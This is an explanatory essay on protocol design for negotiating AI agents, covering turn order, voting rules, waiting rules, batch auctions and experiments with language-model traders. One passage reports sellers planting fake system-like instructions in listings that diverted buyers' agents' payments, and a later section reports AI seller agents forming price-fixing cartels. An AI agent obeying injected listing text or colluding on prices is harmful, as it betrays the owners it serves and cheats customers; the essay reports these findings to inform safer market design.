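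With repetition, the same players meet again, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. Mediation lets a player hand its move to a third party whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". A contract makes players pay one another depending on what they do. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cheating always earns 1 point more than cooperating, so a contract that makes a cheating player pay the other 2 points makes cooperation the better choice. This payment is a decommitment penalty. For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals and voted on which to use.

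The table gives the average payoff across the four games, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the last column, models that earn more make up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps.

| Support | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
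| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, mediation and contracts all still sustained cooperation when selection favoured the models that did best for themselves. Models that failed to cooperate earned less and became rarer, whereas without these mechanisms selection removed the more cooperative models. This is a weaker test than the one in the Diplomacy study, because selection only changed how common each of the six existing models was, and no agent searched for the best moment to cheat. The contracts and mediators also worked automatically, with no disputes over what had happened.

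Reputation did worst, although in theory it can also support cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, and longer records made matters worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use such records better. Until a test shows that they do, a marketplace shouldn't rely on ratings alone to make strangers keep their agreements.

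Contracts can also support cooperation but leave the gains unequal. In a mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than an equal share of full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also found that agents that write their own contracts perform poorly when their positions are unequal. An operator that lets agents draft their own penalties should check what each side would owe for leaving. A contract that charged the seller 5 for leaving the bicycle deal and the buyer 50 would bind the buyer but barely restrain the seller.

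## Ordering turns among three or more parties

A deal between two agents needs the consent of both, but when there are three, two can make a deal at the third's expense. The protocol therefore also needs a voting rule that requires either a majority or unanimous agreement. An agent can also move in the middle of the order, after seeing some of the others' moves but not all.

### Two protocols for choosing a meeting date

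Suppose three agents are arranging a meeting for their owners, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The table shows what each day is worth to each owner. Not meeting is worth 0 to all of them.

| Day | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Thursday | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Friday | 1 | 4 | 10 |

In the first round, each agent holds out for its owner's favourite day. After that, it accepts any day worth at least 5, and when it makes an offer it names the best day it hasn't yet proposed.

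Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, set out two protocols for such talks. The Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol (SAOP) extends two-party alternating offers to a whole table. On its turn, an agent can accept the latest offer, replace it with another, or walk away, which ends the talks for everyone. An offer becomes the deal when all the other agents accept it one after another:

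1. Ana's agent proposes Monday.
2. Ben's agent replaces that with Wednesday.
3. Chloe's agent replaces that with Friday.
4. Ana's agent proposes Tuesday.
5. Ben's agent accepts.
6. Chloe's agent accepts, and the meeting is on Tuesday.

If Ben's agent had opened, with turns passing in the same direction, its second offer would have been Thursday, and the other two would have accepted it. Who opens therefore determines which of two acceptable days the agents agree on. Each new offer also cancels the previous one. If Ben's agent had answered Tuesday with Thursday, Chloe's agent could no longer have accepted Tuesday, although Tuesday suits Chloe better.

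In the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol (AMOP), each agent makes a bid in turn, then all the agents vote on each bid in order. The first bid that everyone accepts becomes the agreement. Agents cannot walk away, so one that wants no deal has to vote against every bid until the deadline.

In the example, the agents first bid Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and all three bids fail. They then bid Tuesday, Thursday and Tuesday. All three agents accept Tuesday in the next vote, and the talks end after 18 messages instead of 6. Thursday would also have passed, but Ben's bid came second and never reached a vote. AMOP still favours the agent whose bid comes first. A shrewder agent for Ben could reject Tuesday to force a vote on Thursday, but Ana's agent might then reject Thursday.

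### How the two protocols compare

The two comparisons of these protocols gave opposite results. In the 2017 chapter, Aydoğan and colleagues had three copies of a simple agent negotiate in ten scenarios, 600 times under each protocol. The agent lowered its demands as a three-minute deadline approached. SAOP produced a higher sum and a higher product of gains in all ten scenarios. In the first, the gains added up to 2.74 under SAOP and 2.44 under AMOP, where each agent could gain at most 1.

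The time spent voting may explain much of this result. The agents completed about 15,000 rounds under SAOP but only 3,000 under AMOP, because each vote took time. Their demands kept falling during the votes, so they may never have proposed some good deals.

Festen (2018) compared the protocols again in *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, which calls AMOP "AMCP". This time the agents were three strong entrants from the 2015 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between bargaining programs. They negotiated 999 times under each protocol over a railway scenario with 655,360 possible deals.

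| Measure | SAOP | AMOP |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Shortfall from the highest possible product of gains | 0.118 | 0.115 |
| Shortfall in the worst-off agent's gain | 0.205 | 0.203 |
| Offers per second | 141 | 43 |
| Median number of offers before agreement | 125 | 48 |
| Average time to agreement | 150 seconds | 147 seconds |

Festen concluded that AMOP was the fairer protocol. The differences in fairness are statistically clear but tiny, at most 3% of the shortfall. The programmers had also written the agents for SAOP, so the agents may not have used all the information AMOP gave them. The two studies suggest that the choice of agent matters more than the choice between these protocols.

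For language-model agents, the choice between SAOP and AMOP may depend on the number of messages, since each message costs money and takes seconds. A full round with three agents takes 3 messages under SAOP and 12 under AMOP. With ten agents, it takes 10 under SAOP and 110 under AMOP. An operator could reduce the 110 to 20 by letting each agent vote on all the bids in a single message, with a random draw if several bids pass.

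Neither study measured how much an agent gains or loses from its place in the order. Festen notes that under SAOP the first agent has more initiative and the last has more information. AMOP reduces this difference but does not remove it, because later bidders still see earlier bids and later voters still see earlier votes. As a remedy, Festen suggests a sealed-envelope version, in which all bids are opened together before a single round of voting. The commit-then-reveal scheme for two agents would also work here.

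### Conceding no faster than the slowest party

When three agents negotiate, one stubborn agent can profit while the other two concede to each other. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), by Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, adapts MiCRO, a simple two-party strategy, to address this problem. A MiCRO agent ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself. It proposes the next deal on its list only if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer.

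An agent with two opponents needs to know whose offers to count. If it keeps pace with the faster one, the third agent can hold its position while the other two concede towards it. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues therefore make the agent keep pace with the slower one.

That rule alone can cause a deadlock. Suppose Ana's agent is waiting for Ben's to concede and repeats an old offer. Ben's agent accepts it, so it makes no new offer. Chloe's agent rejects the offer and, because it is also waiting for Ben's, repeats an old one. Nobody has made a new offer, and the same thing can happen in every later round. The solution is to count accepting a new offer as a concession, just like making one.

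Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested MiCRO under SAOP against the competition winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. MiCRO averaged 81.4 points out of 100 and the runner-up 80.5, a gap that may be due to chance. MiCRO reached agreement less often than the runner-up (92.6% of negotiations compared with 98.3%) but got more from each deal.

Its results on stability are more useful to a designer. When all three agents used MiCRO, each averaged 83.7, and an agent that switched to one of the other three strategies would have averaged 75.9 or less. Three copies of the 2017 winner, PonPoko, were also stable, but averaged only 74.6 each. The same protocol can therefore be stable at higher or lower scores, depending on which agents people bring to it. The test covered only four strategies and no agents that colluded.

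### Voting rules and the power to propose

SAOP and AMOP both require unanimity. David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model is the standard one for comparing unanimity with majority rule. Suppose three shops have earned a rebate of 100 on a joint order and must divide it. In each round, the operator randomly picks one shop's agent to propose a division, and all three agents vote. If the proposal fails, the rebate loses 10% of its value and the operator picks again.

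Before any draw, the agents are in identical positions, so each expects a third of the rebate, or 33.3. After a failed vote, that expectation is worth 0.9 × 33.3 = 30. An agent will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least 30.

Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote. It gives 30 to one agent, nothing to the other, and keeps 70. Under unanimity it has to pay both agents 30, so it keeps 40. In general, with n agents, q votes needed and a discount factor δ, the proposer keeps

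1 − δ(q − 1)/n

of the total. With much shorter rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, the proposer would keep 67% under majority rule and 34% under unanimity. Speeding up the talks thus removes nearly all of the proposer's advantage under unanimity but very little of it under majority rule, where the advantage comes mainly from being able to leave someone out.

The random draw is fair beforehand, because each agent has the same chance of every role and expects 33.3 under either rule. After the draw, the division is 70, 30 and 0 under majority rule, and 40, 30 and 30 under unanimity. Shops that split a rebate every month can expect these differences to average out slowly, but shops that meet only once cannot. After twelve draws, a shop's average would have a standard deviation of about 8 under majority rule and 1.4 under unanimity.

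Under majority rule, a fixed rotation is much worse than a random draw, though it looks fairer. Suppose agents A, B and C propose in that order, and every proposer takes the whole rebate. If A's proposal fails, B will take everything and C will get nothing, so C has no reason to refuse A, and A can win C's vote for almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to every later proposer, so the pattern sustains itself. Drawing the proposer at random each round prevents this, because C might be the next to propose.

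A fixed rotation does little harm when every party must agree to the deal. Suppose A, B and C take turns proposing how to split 100, and each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 10%. If A proposes first and keeps x, it has to give B 0.9x, because B could refuse and get x as the next proposer. It has to give C 0.81x, because after a refusal C would move up to B's place and get 0.9x one round later. The shares add up to 100 when x is 36.9, so A gets 36.9, B gets 33.2 and C gets 29.9.

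| How the proposer is chosen | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| New draw each round | 70, 30, 0 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Fixed rotation | 100, 0, 0 | 36.9, 33.2, 29.9 |

These figures assume that agents respond only to the current offer and their prospects in later rounds. If they also reward or punish past behaviour, other divisions can be stable. The proposer must also work out which partner will accept the least. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) points out that this is difficult even under fairly simple protocols, because the proposer must predict how talks would continue after a refusal.

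Language models sometimes fail at a simpler version of this task. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of a model represent different groups, with one copy controlling the only offer. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each with two versions of the messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left a group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, only two passed. Both benefited every group, and a plan that would have done this existed in all 12 games.

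Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with a Qwen model. In one of them, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The proposer could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, but it chose one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group's representative vetoed it, so the proposer's group got 41 instead of 57.

In every game, the representative that stood to lose had asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 of 60 games, but in 31 of 60 when the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters approved all 37 of these offers and vetoed all 83 that would have hurt one of them. The veto prevented exploitation but didn't let the voters put a better plan to the vote. An operator that knows every group's payoffs could show the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Alternatively, an operator could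 put the vetoing party's own request to a vote next, though Ali didn't test this.

### Negotiating with several parties in sequence

Some negotiations with many parties consist of separate two-party negotiations that share one participant. Suppose the bicycle's seller meets three buyers one after another and must accept or refuse each one's final price before meeting the next. Each price is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The seller should accept any price from the last buyer, which will be 70 on average, so it should refuse less than 70 from the second. If it follows that rule, it can expect 77.5 on average after refusing the first buyer, so it should refuse less than 77.5 from the first. A buyer who offers 60 can therefore get the bicycle only by coming last.

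In the 2025 Automated Negotiation League, part of the same yearly competition, entrants had to build agents for talks of this kind. A "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents in turn, using alternating offers, and its score depended on the combination of deals it made. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe two of the scenarios:

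- **Job Hunt.** The center agent scores only its best deal. An early job offer therefore becomes its reservation price with later employers.
- **Target Quantity.** The center agent wants a total of, say, 10 units from several sellers. If it buys 8 from the first, it needs only 2 more, and a later seller with a low price for 10 has little to offer it.

The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of partners. With 20 possible deals or no deal for each partner, five partners produce about 4.1 million combinations. Some entrants avoided the problem by assuming that they would make no more deals. Others estimated the chances of later deals, or assumed that their plans would work out exactly. Of the two joint winners, RUFL estimated probabilities and SAC Agent ignored future deals, so looking ahead brought no clear advantage in this contest.

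*CARC2025* (Ma, Wang and colleagues) describes an entrant that was strict with early partners and more flexible with later ones. With five partners, the lowest value it would accept at the end of a negotiation fell from 54% of the value of its best available deal with the first partner to 30% with the last. An edge agent knew its own position but not how many others would follow, so it couldn't tell whether it was the center agent's last chance. A designer who reveals the number of edge agents gives the last one more bargaining power.

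Holding the talks in parallel removes these positions, as long as the shared agent waits for everyone's final answer, as the tent buyer did. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies how many talks a buyer should run at once when it can keep only one deal. If the talks must run in sequence, a random order at least gives every partner an equal chance of each position.

### Speaking order in groups of language models

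Language models can also respond to speaking order in ways that bargaining theory doesn't predict. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, September 2026) tested this in debates over multiple-choice questions. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer won. The study covered ten pairs of models and about 800 questions.

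Xu and colleagues looked at debates in which the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won. The stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy on all questions was 68.8% and 66.4%, respectively. An instruction to be less agreeable raised the stronger model's win rate by 9.6 points when it spoke last, which suggests that part of the disadvantage came from giving in to earlier speakers. The study didn't test the middle position.

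*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) reports a first-mover advantage in a game where models propose laws and vote on them. The first proposer's law won in 25% of games among copies of one model and in 12% of games among different models. The paper concludes that first movers have more influence among similar agents, but the groups of copies had five members and the mixed groups had ten, so choosing winners at random would already give 20% and 10%. The first proposer did about a fifth to a quarter better than chance in both settings, and variation between games was large enough that it could explain the difference. The agents also wrote their proposals independently in each round, so the game is a poor test of speaking order.

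Debate results probably apply only partly to negotiation. Debating agents all want the right answer and lose nothing by adopting another agent's view, but a negotiating agent that gives way loses its owner money or a convenient date. Ali's voters rejected every offer that hurt their group, whatever the proposer wanted, and the two-party supply-contract experiment found almost no advantage in going first. Speaking order is more likely to matter when agents have similar interests or are unsure what a deal is worth. For example, three agents could settle on Tuesday because one of them mentioned it first, even if Thursday were slightly better for all of them.

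An operator can guard against this by collecting each agent's preferred options privately before anyone speaks, then drawing a new speaking order each round.

### Testing protocols in simulated climate talks

Researchers can also hold the agents' situation fixed and vary the protocol. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, built a simulation, RICE-N, for this purpose. Each agent runs a fictitious region and decides how much to save, trade and cut emissions in each five-year step. It learns by trial and error to maximise its region's long-term consumption. The negotiation rules are a separate component that researchers can replace without changing the simulated climate or economy.

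Zhang and colleagues compared a version without negotiation with one that allowed two-party deals. In the second version, each region sends every other region a proposal that sets a minimum emission cut for each of the two. With ten regions, that makes 90 proposals. The software then prevents each region from cutting less than the highest minimum in any deal it has joined. Over 100 simulations of each version, global temperature rose less with negotiation than without it. Because the software enforced the deals, the result doesn't show what would happen if regions could break their promises.

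The simulation can also use a voting rule that requires neither a majority nor unanimity. In a "climate club", a randomly chosen region proposes a minimum emission cut for members and a minimum tariff on imports from non-members. Each of the other regions then decides whether to join. No region can block the club, but the tariff can hurt those that stay out.

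## Designing the rules of a marketplace of agents

When three agents arrange a meeting, each gets a turn before the talks end, but agents in an open marketplace may not. A buyer's agent can usually pay as soon as it sees an acceptable offer, so a seller that answers a few seconds late may lose the sale. An operator can make buyers wait, collect offers into batches or hide some prices, but each of these rules has drawbacks.

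### The race to answer first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fast answer is worth in a simulated market where every customer and every business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search the catalogue, exchange messages with businesses, receive order proposals and pay for one by giving the proposal's number. An order was worth about twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

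When the researchers gave customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible for customers. But every model favoured the first proposal to arrive. Agents chose it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, since it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

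These rates don't show how much the customers lost, because an agent that takes the first of several equally good proposals loses nothing and saves time. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to 100. A buyer that compares offers carefully should do at least as well with more of them, but the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with long lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. The extra text may also have confused the models, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

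The bias gives sellers a reason to spend money on speed rather than on lower prices. Suppose three bicycle shops each gain 25 from a sale, and buyers' agents choose the first proposal 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%, whatever the prices. The slowest shop expects to gain 1.25 per customer. If it became the fastest, it would expect 20, so it could pay up to 18.75 per customer for quicker servers. If it cut its price by 10 instead, it would win no extra customers and lose 10 on each sale. The fastest shop could raise its price almost to the buyer's limit. A shop might also switch to a smaller model that responds sooner but interprets customers' requests less accurately.

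The rules of the simulated market in this experiment let an agent pay at any moment. A rule that makes the agent wait before paying protects buyers whichever model they use. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently, but an operator shouldn't rely on that.

### How long a buyer should wait

In the contract net of 1980, the program that announced a task also set a deadline for bids. It ranked the bids as they arrived and awarded the task at once if one was satisfactory. Otherwise, it kept waiting.

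Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, describe a modern version for personal agents. One agent sends a call for proposals, others reply with offers, and software applies one of three rules: take the first valid offer, wait for a limited number of replies, or wait for all of them. A time limit is a common alternative to a limit on replies.

Suppose the buyer whose limit is 100 asks three shops for a bicycle. Shop A can sell for as little as 75, shop B for 65 and shop C for 40. A offers 85 after 2 seconds, B offers 78 after 6 seconds, and C offers 62 after 20 seconds.

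| Rule | Decision after | Price | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first valid offer | 2 seconds | 85 | 15 | 25 |
| Wait 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 78 | 22 | 35 |
| Wait for all three | 20 seconds | 62 | 38 | 60 |

Waiting for all three offers leaves the buyer 23 better off than taking the first. Waiting would be worse only if each of the extra 18 seconds cost the buyer more than about 1.28, which is hard to imagine for a bicycle. The rule also affects what the shops offer. Shop A can ask for 99 if it knows that the buyer takes the first valid offer and that it will be fastest, but if it knows the buyer will compare three offers, it has to consider what B and C might charge.

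Waiting for every shop to reply works badly in a large market. If each shop independently has a 90% chance of replying within 10 seconds, there is a 73% chance that three shops all reply in time, but only a 35% chance that ten do. The rule therefore needs a final deadline.

Later replies also save the buyer less. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 90. The lowest of n offers then averages 60 + 30/(n + 1), which is 75 with one offer, 67.5 with three and 62.7 with ten. The second and third offers together save the buyer an average of 7.5, and the next seven save less than 5. A buyer that calls ten shops could reasonably stop at the fourth or fifth reply. If slower shops tend to be cheaper, as in the table, it should wait longer.

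A buyer can also stop early when an offer is good enough, as in the contract net. Suppose waiting for each further reply costs the buyer 1, and the best offer so far is r. Another offer would save (r − 60)²/60 on average, which is less than 1 when r is below about 67.7, so the buyer should accept the first offer below that threshold. That rule rejects 85 and 78 and accepts 62. If waiting costs 0.1 per reply, the threshold falls to about 62.4. The buyer must keep the threshold secret, because otherwise every shop that can afford to sell for less than 67.7 will ask for 67.7.

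Every rule that involves waiting requires offers to be fixed and sealed. If shop C could see shop B's offer of 78, it would ask for 77 instead of 62.

Lorenzoni and colleagues tested their system with up to 12 bidders, but the bidders were short Python scripts that usually answered within about ten milliseconds. They counted messages and measured delays but did not record whether any rule led to better prices, and they defined two of the three rules differently in the experiments than in the design. With 12 bidders and a rule that closed each call at the first valid response, six calls brought in 36 offers instead of 72, so the initiating agent never saw the other half. Language models take seconds to answer and vary much more than scripts, so the choice of rule would matter more with them.

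### How to present the offers

Besides setting a wait before payment, the operator has to decide when the buyer's agent sees the offers. If the server forwards them as they arrive, the agent may already favour the first one by the time it is allowed to pay. To avoid this, the server can hold the offers in a buffer like the one for simultaneous moves and release them together.

The agent then sees a list of search results, and some models favour a particular position in it. Bansal and colleagues placed three identical businesses in different positions in the results. The strongest models chose each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

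Shuffling the list for each buyer prevents any shop from profiting from this habit, but it doesn't stop agents from favoring the top offer. A buyer's agent that always takes it would pay 75 on average in the example (the mean of 85, 78 and 62), which is better than 85 but still 13 more than necessary. When the goods are identical, the operator should let ordinary software sort the offers by price. When they differ, the software can remove offers that miss a stated requirement, such as a frame size, and leave the model to judge the rest.

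The operator should also limit what sellers can write in their listings. In another test, Bansal and colleagues let one business add invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about its rivals, or text that looked like instructions from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the business that had written them. A waiting rule doesn't help against this, because the agent reads the false claims however long it waits. Separate fields for price, features and verified ratings would give a seller less room to plant such text.

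### Trading in batches

A call for offers has one buyer. When many buyers and sellers trade the same thing, the operator can hold their orders and process them all at the same moment. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this for stock exchanges in 2015. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news arrives, the fastest trader can buy at an old price before the seller withdraws it. Traders had spent heavily on speed, including on a new cable between Chicago and New York that saved three milliseconds on the round trip. Budish and colleagues studied a fund and a futures contract that both track the same American share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical time that their prices stayed out of line fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each such gap hardly changed, so traders could still gain by being first.

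In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects sealed orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills the orders that match at a single price. Suppose four buyers will pay up to 100, 85, 70 and 55 for identical bicycles, and four sellers will take no less than 40, 50, 65 and 90. If everyone bids honestly, the exchange ranks the buyers from highest to lowest and the sellers from lowest to highest. The first three pairs can trade and the fourth can't. Any price from 65 to 70 suits all six traders, so the exchange can choose 67.5. The gaps between the buyers' and sellers' limits in the three pairs are 60, 35 and 5, so the total surplus is 100.

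With continuous trading, the result depends on who meets whom. If the buyer at 70 trades with the seller at 40, the buyer at 55 with the seller at 50, and the buyer at 100 with the seller at 65, there are again three trades. The surplus is 30 + 5 + 35 = 70, which is 30 less than in the batch, because the buyer at 85 is left with a seller who wants 90.

Batches also make speed less valuable. Suppose one agent reacts to news in 2 seconds and another in 10. In continuous trading, the faster agent always gets there first. With one-minute batches, its speed matters only if the news arrives between 10 and 2 seconds before the batch closes, when the slower agent can't react in time. That happens about 13% of the time with one-minute batches and about 0.2% with hourly ones.

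Traders in a batch still have some incentive to misstate their limits. The seller whose limit is 65 could ask for 69, which would raise the common price from 67.5 to 69.5. This incentive shrinks as the market grows, because each trader is less likely to set the price.

The main drawback of batching is delay. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) identifies slower price discovery as the trade-off, since prices take longer to reflect what traders know. The delay is worse in a market with few traders. If one buyer and one seller arrive each hour on average, an hourly batch contains at least one of each only 40% of the time, and even then it is often just a sealed-bid sale between two parties. A daily batch would almost always have enough traders, but they would wait half a day on average. Second-hand bicycles also differ in size and condition, so a single price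 rarely makes sense for them. Batches suit standard goods such as electricity, computing time or identical tents.

Aldridge describes allocation, the decision about who gets what, as the layer missing from the protocols for commerce between agents. A2A, for example, has no rule for which of several competing buyers gets an item.

### When agents are too slow to trade

Most exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. In laboratory experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962, people who knew only their own price limits quickly found the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with language models.

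Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had price limits from $0.75 to $3.25, spaced so that the efficient result was six trades at about $2. In each of five rounds, the software drew an agent at random up to 300 times from those that hadn't yet traded. The chosen agent could post a price only if that price improved on the best one from its own side. If a bid reached the lowest asking price, or an asking price reached the highest bid, the trade went through at the price already posted. The researchers ran each model ten times.

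| Traders | Trades, round 1 | Trades, round 5 | Share of surplus, round 1 | Share of surplus, round 5 | Price spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47% | 67% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 6.2 | 79% | 91% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.1 | 83% | 72% | 28.1 |
| People (1962) | 5 | 6 | – | – | 3.5 |

The last column gives the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2. None of the models matched people on this measure, though the smallest came closest. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

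The agents mostly improved their prices by one cent at a time, and the GPT-5.4 agents rarely traded until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. At a cent per turn, a $1 gap takes 100 turns to close, so a 300-turn round has room for about three trades, which is close to what the GPT-5.4 agents made. These agents held out too long, whereas agents in the simulated restaurant market accepted offers too quickly. An operator's rules therefore need to account for both mistakes, though the results don't show that newer models are more patient in general, because the models and the tasks both differed.

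One possible remedy for the slow trading is a minimum step. If each new price had to improve on the last by at least 10 cents, the same gap would close within ten turns. A batch auction would avoid the problem, because an agent that submits one sealed price has no reason to change its price a cent at a time. Struski and colleagues did not test either remedy.

Who moved first affected the agents' opening prices. When a GPT-5.4 seller posted the first price in the market, buyers usually opened at their own reservation prices, and sellers did the same when a buyer moved first. There was one exception to this pattern. The agents that moved second did not need to open at their reservation prices, since they could have started with a better price for themselves and revised it later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern was partly reversed, and in some runs the side that moved first opened at its reservation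 price.

Opening at a reservation price does less harm under these rules than in two-party talks. A buyer that bids $2.50 when a seller is already asking $2 pays only $2. But a bid below every asking price stays on display, and any seller can accept it and take the whole gain. Over many rounds, the random draw gives each side the same chance of moving first, but one side still starts each round at a disadvantage. Stock exchanges commonly open the day with a batch auction before continuous trading starts, and a marketplace of agents could do the same.

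### Markets with real goods

Simulated markets give every agent exact limits, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real owners and real belongings. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then traded in a Slack channel, and the owners couldn't intervene.

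The software gave turns to agents in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Faster models got no extra turns, so agents no longer had to race to respond. The outcome still depended partly on luck, because when two buyers wanted the same item, the first to get a turn could close the deal. Offers had no set format. One agent looking for a bike began by telling the whole channel it had up to $100 to spend. An agent selling a broken folding bike for its owner might have exploited this, but it asked for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65.

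In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Anthropic also ran three other versions at the same time, without telling the participants how they differed. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. When Haiku sold the folding bike to the same buyer, it got $38.

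Instructions mattered less. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After adjustment for asking price, the instruction had no statistically clear effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less, either.

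People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the quality of agents to shape the demand for them, but this effect can't protect owners who don't know that their agent did badly. An operator that keeps records of similar sales could tell each owner how the price compared.

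In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents bargained for books the employees would like. Each agent learned its owner's tastes from a chat of about five minutes. Participants also ranked ten books, and an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. *Project Swap* attributes the market's shortfall mainly to what the agents didn't know about their owners, and less to how they traded. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions.

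Neither trial varied the protocol, so the results can't show how much protocols matter. Project Deal's design would suit such a comparison well. The operator could run four parallel markets with the same agents and goods, using random turns in two and delivering messages as they arrive in the other two, and then compare prices and the number of deals.

A book swap can also be settled without bargaining. Suppose Ana most wants Ben's book, Ben wants Chloe's and Chloe wants Ana's. No two of them would agree to a direct swap, but a three-way exchange gives everyone their first choice. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a method for finding all such loops, and credited it to David Gale. Each person points to the owner of the book they most want, or to themselves if they prefer their own. Everyone in a loop gets the book they pointed to and leaves, and the rest point again. Nobody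 can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the order of turns doesn't affect the result. But the method depends on the rankings it receives, so if an agent misjudges its owner's preference in two out of five pairs of books, the owner may get the wrong one.

### When sellers coordinate prices

The rules for a single sale are designed for sellers that compete. Sellers that meet repeatedly may do better by keeping prices high together. The agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment did this both when they had a private channel and when they had only public listings. Each agent paid 10 for its goods, and under standard theory, sellers of identical goods should undercut one another until the price is close to that cost. But in the private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market.

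*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports a similar result from auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages and told agents they could stay silent, but cartels still formed.

An example shows why visible prices can be enough. Two shops buy identical bicycles for 40 each. One customer comes each day, pays up to 100 and buys from the cheaper shop, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 100, each makes an average profit of 30 a day. If one cuts its price to 99, it makes 59 a day until the other reacts.

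Suppose the other shop checks the listings every second and matches any cut before the next customer arrives. Both shops then charge 99 and gain 29.5 a day, so the first shop earns less than it did before the cut. Neither shop has any reason to lower its price, even if the two never communicate.

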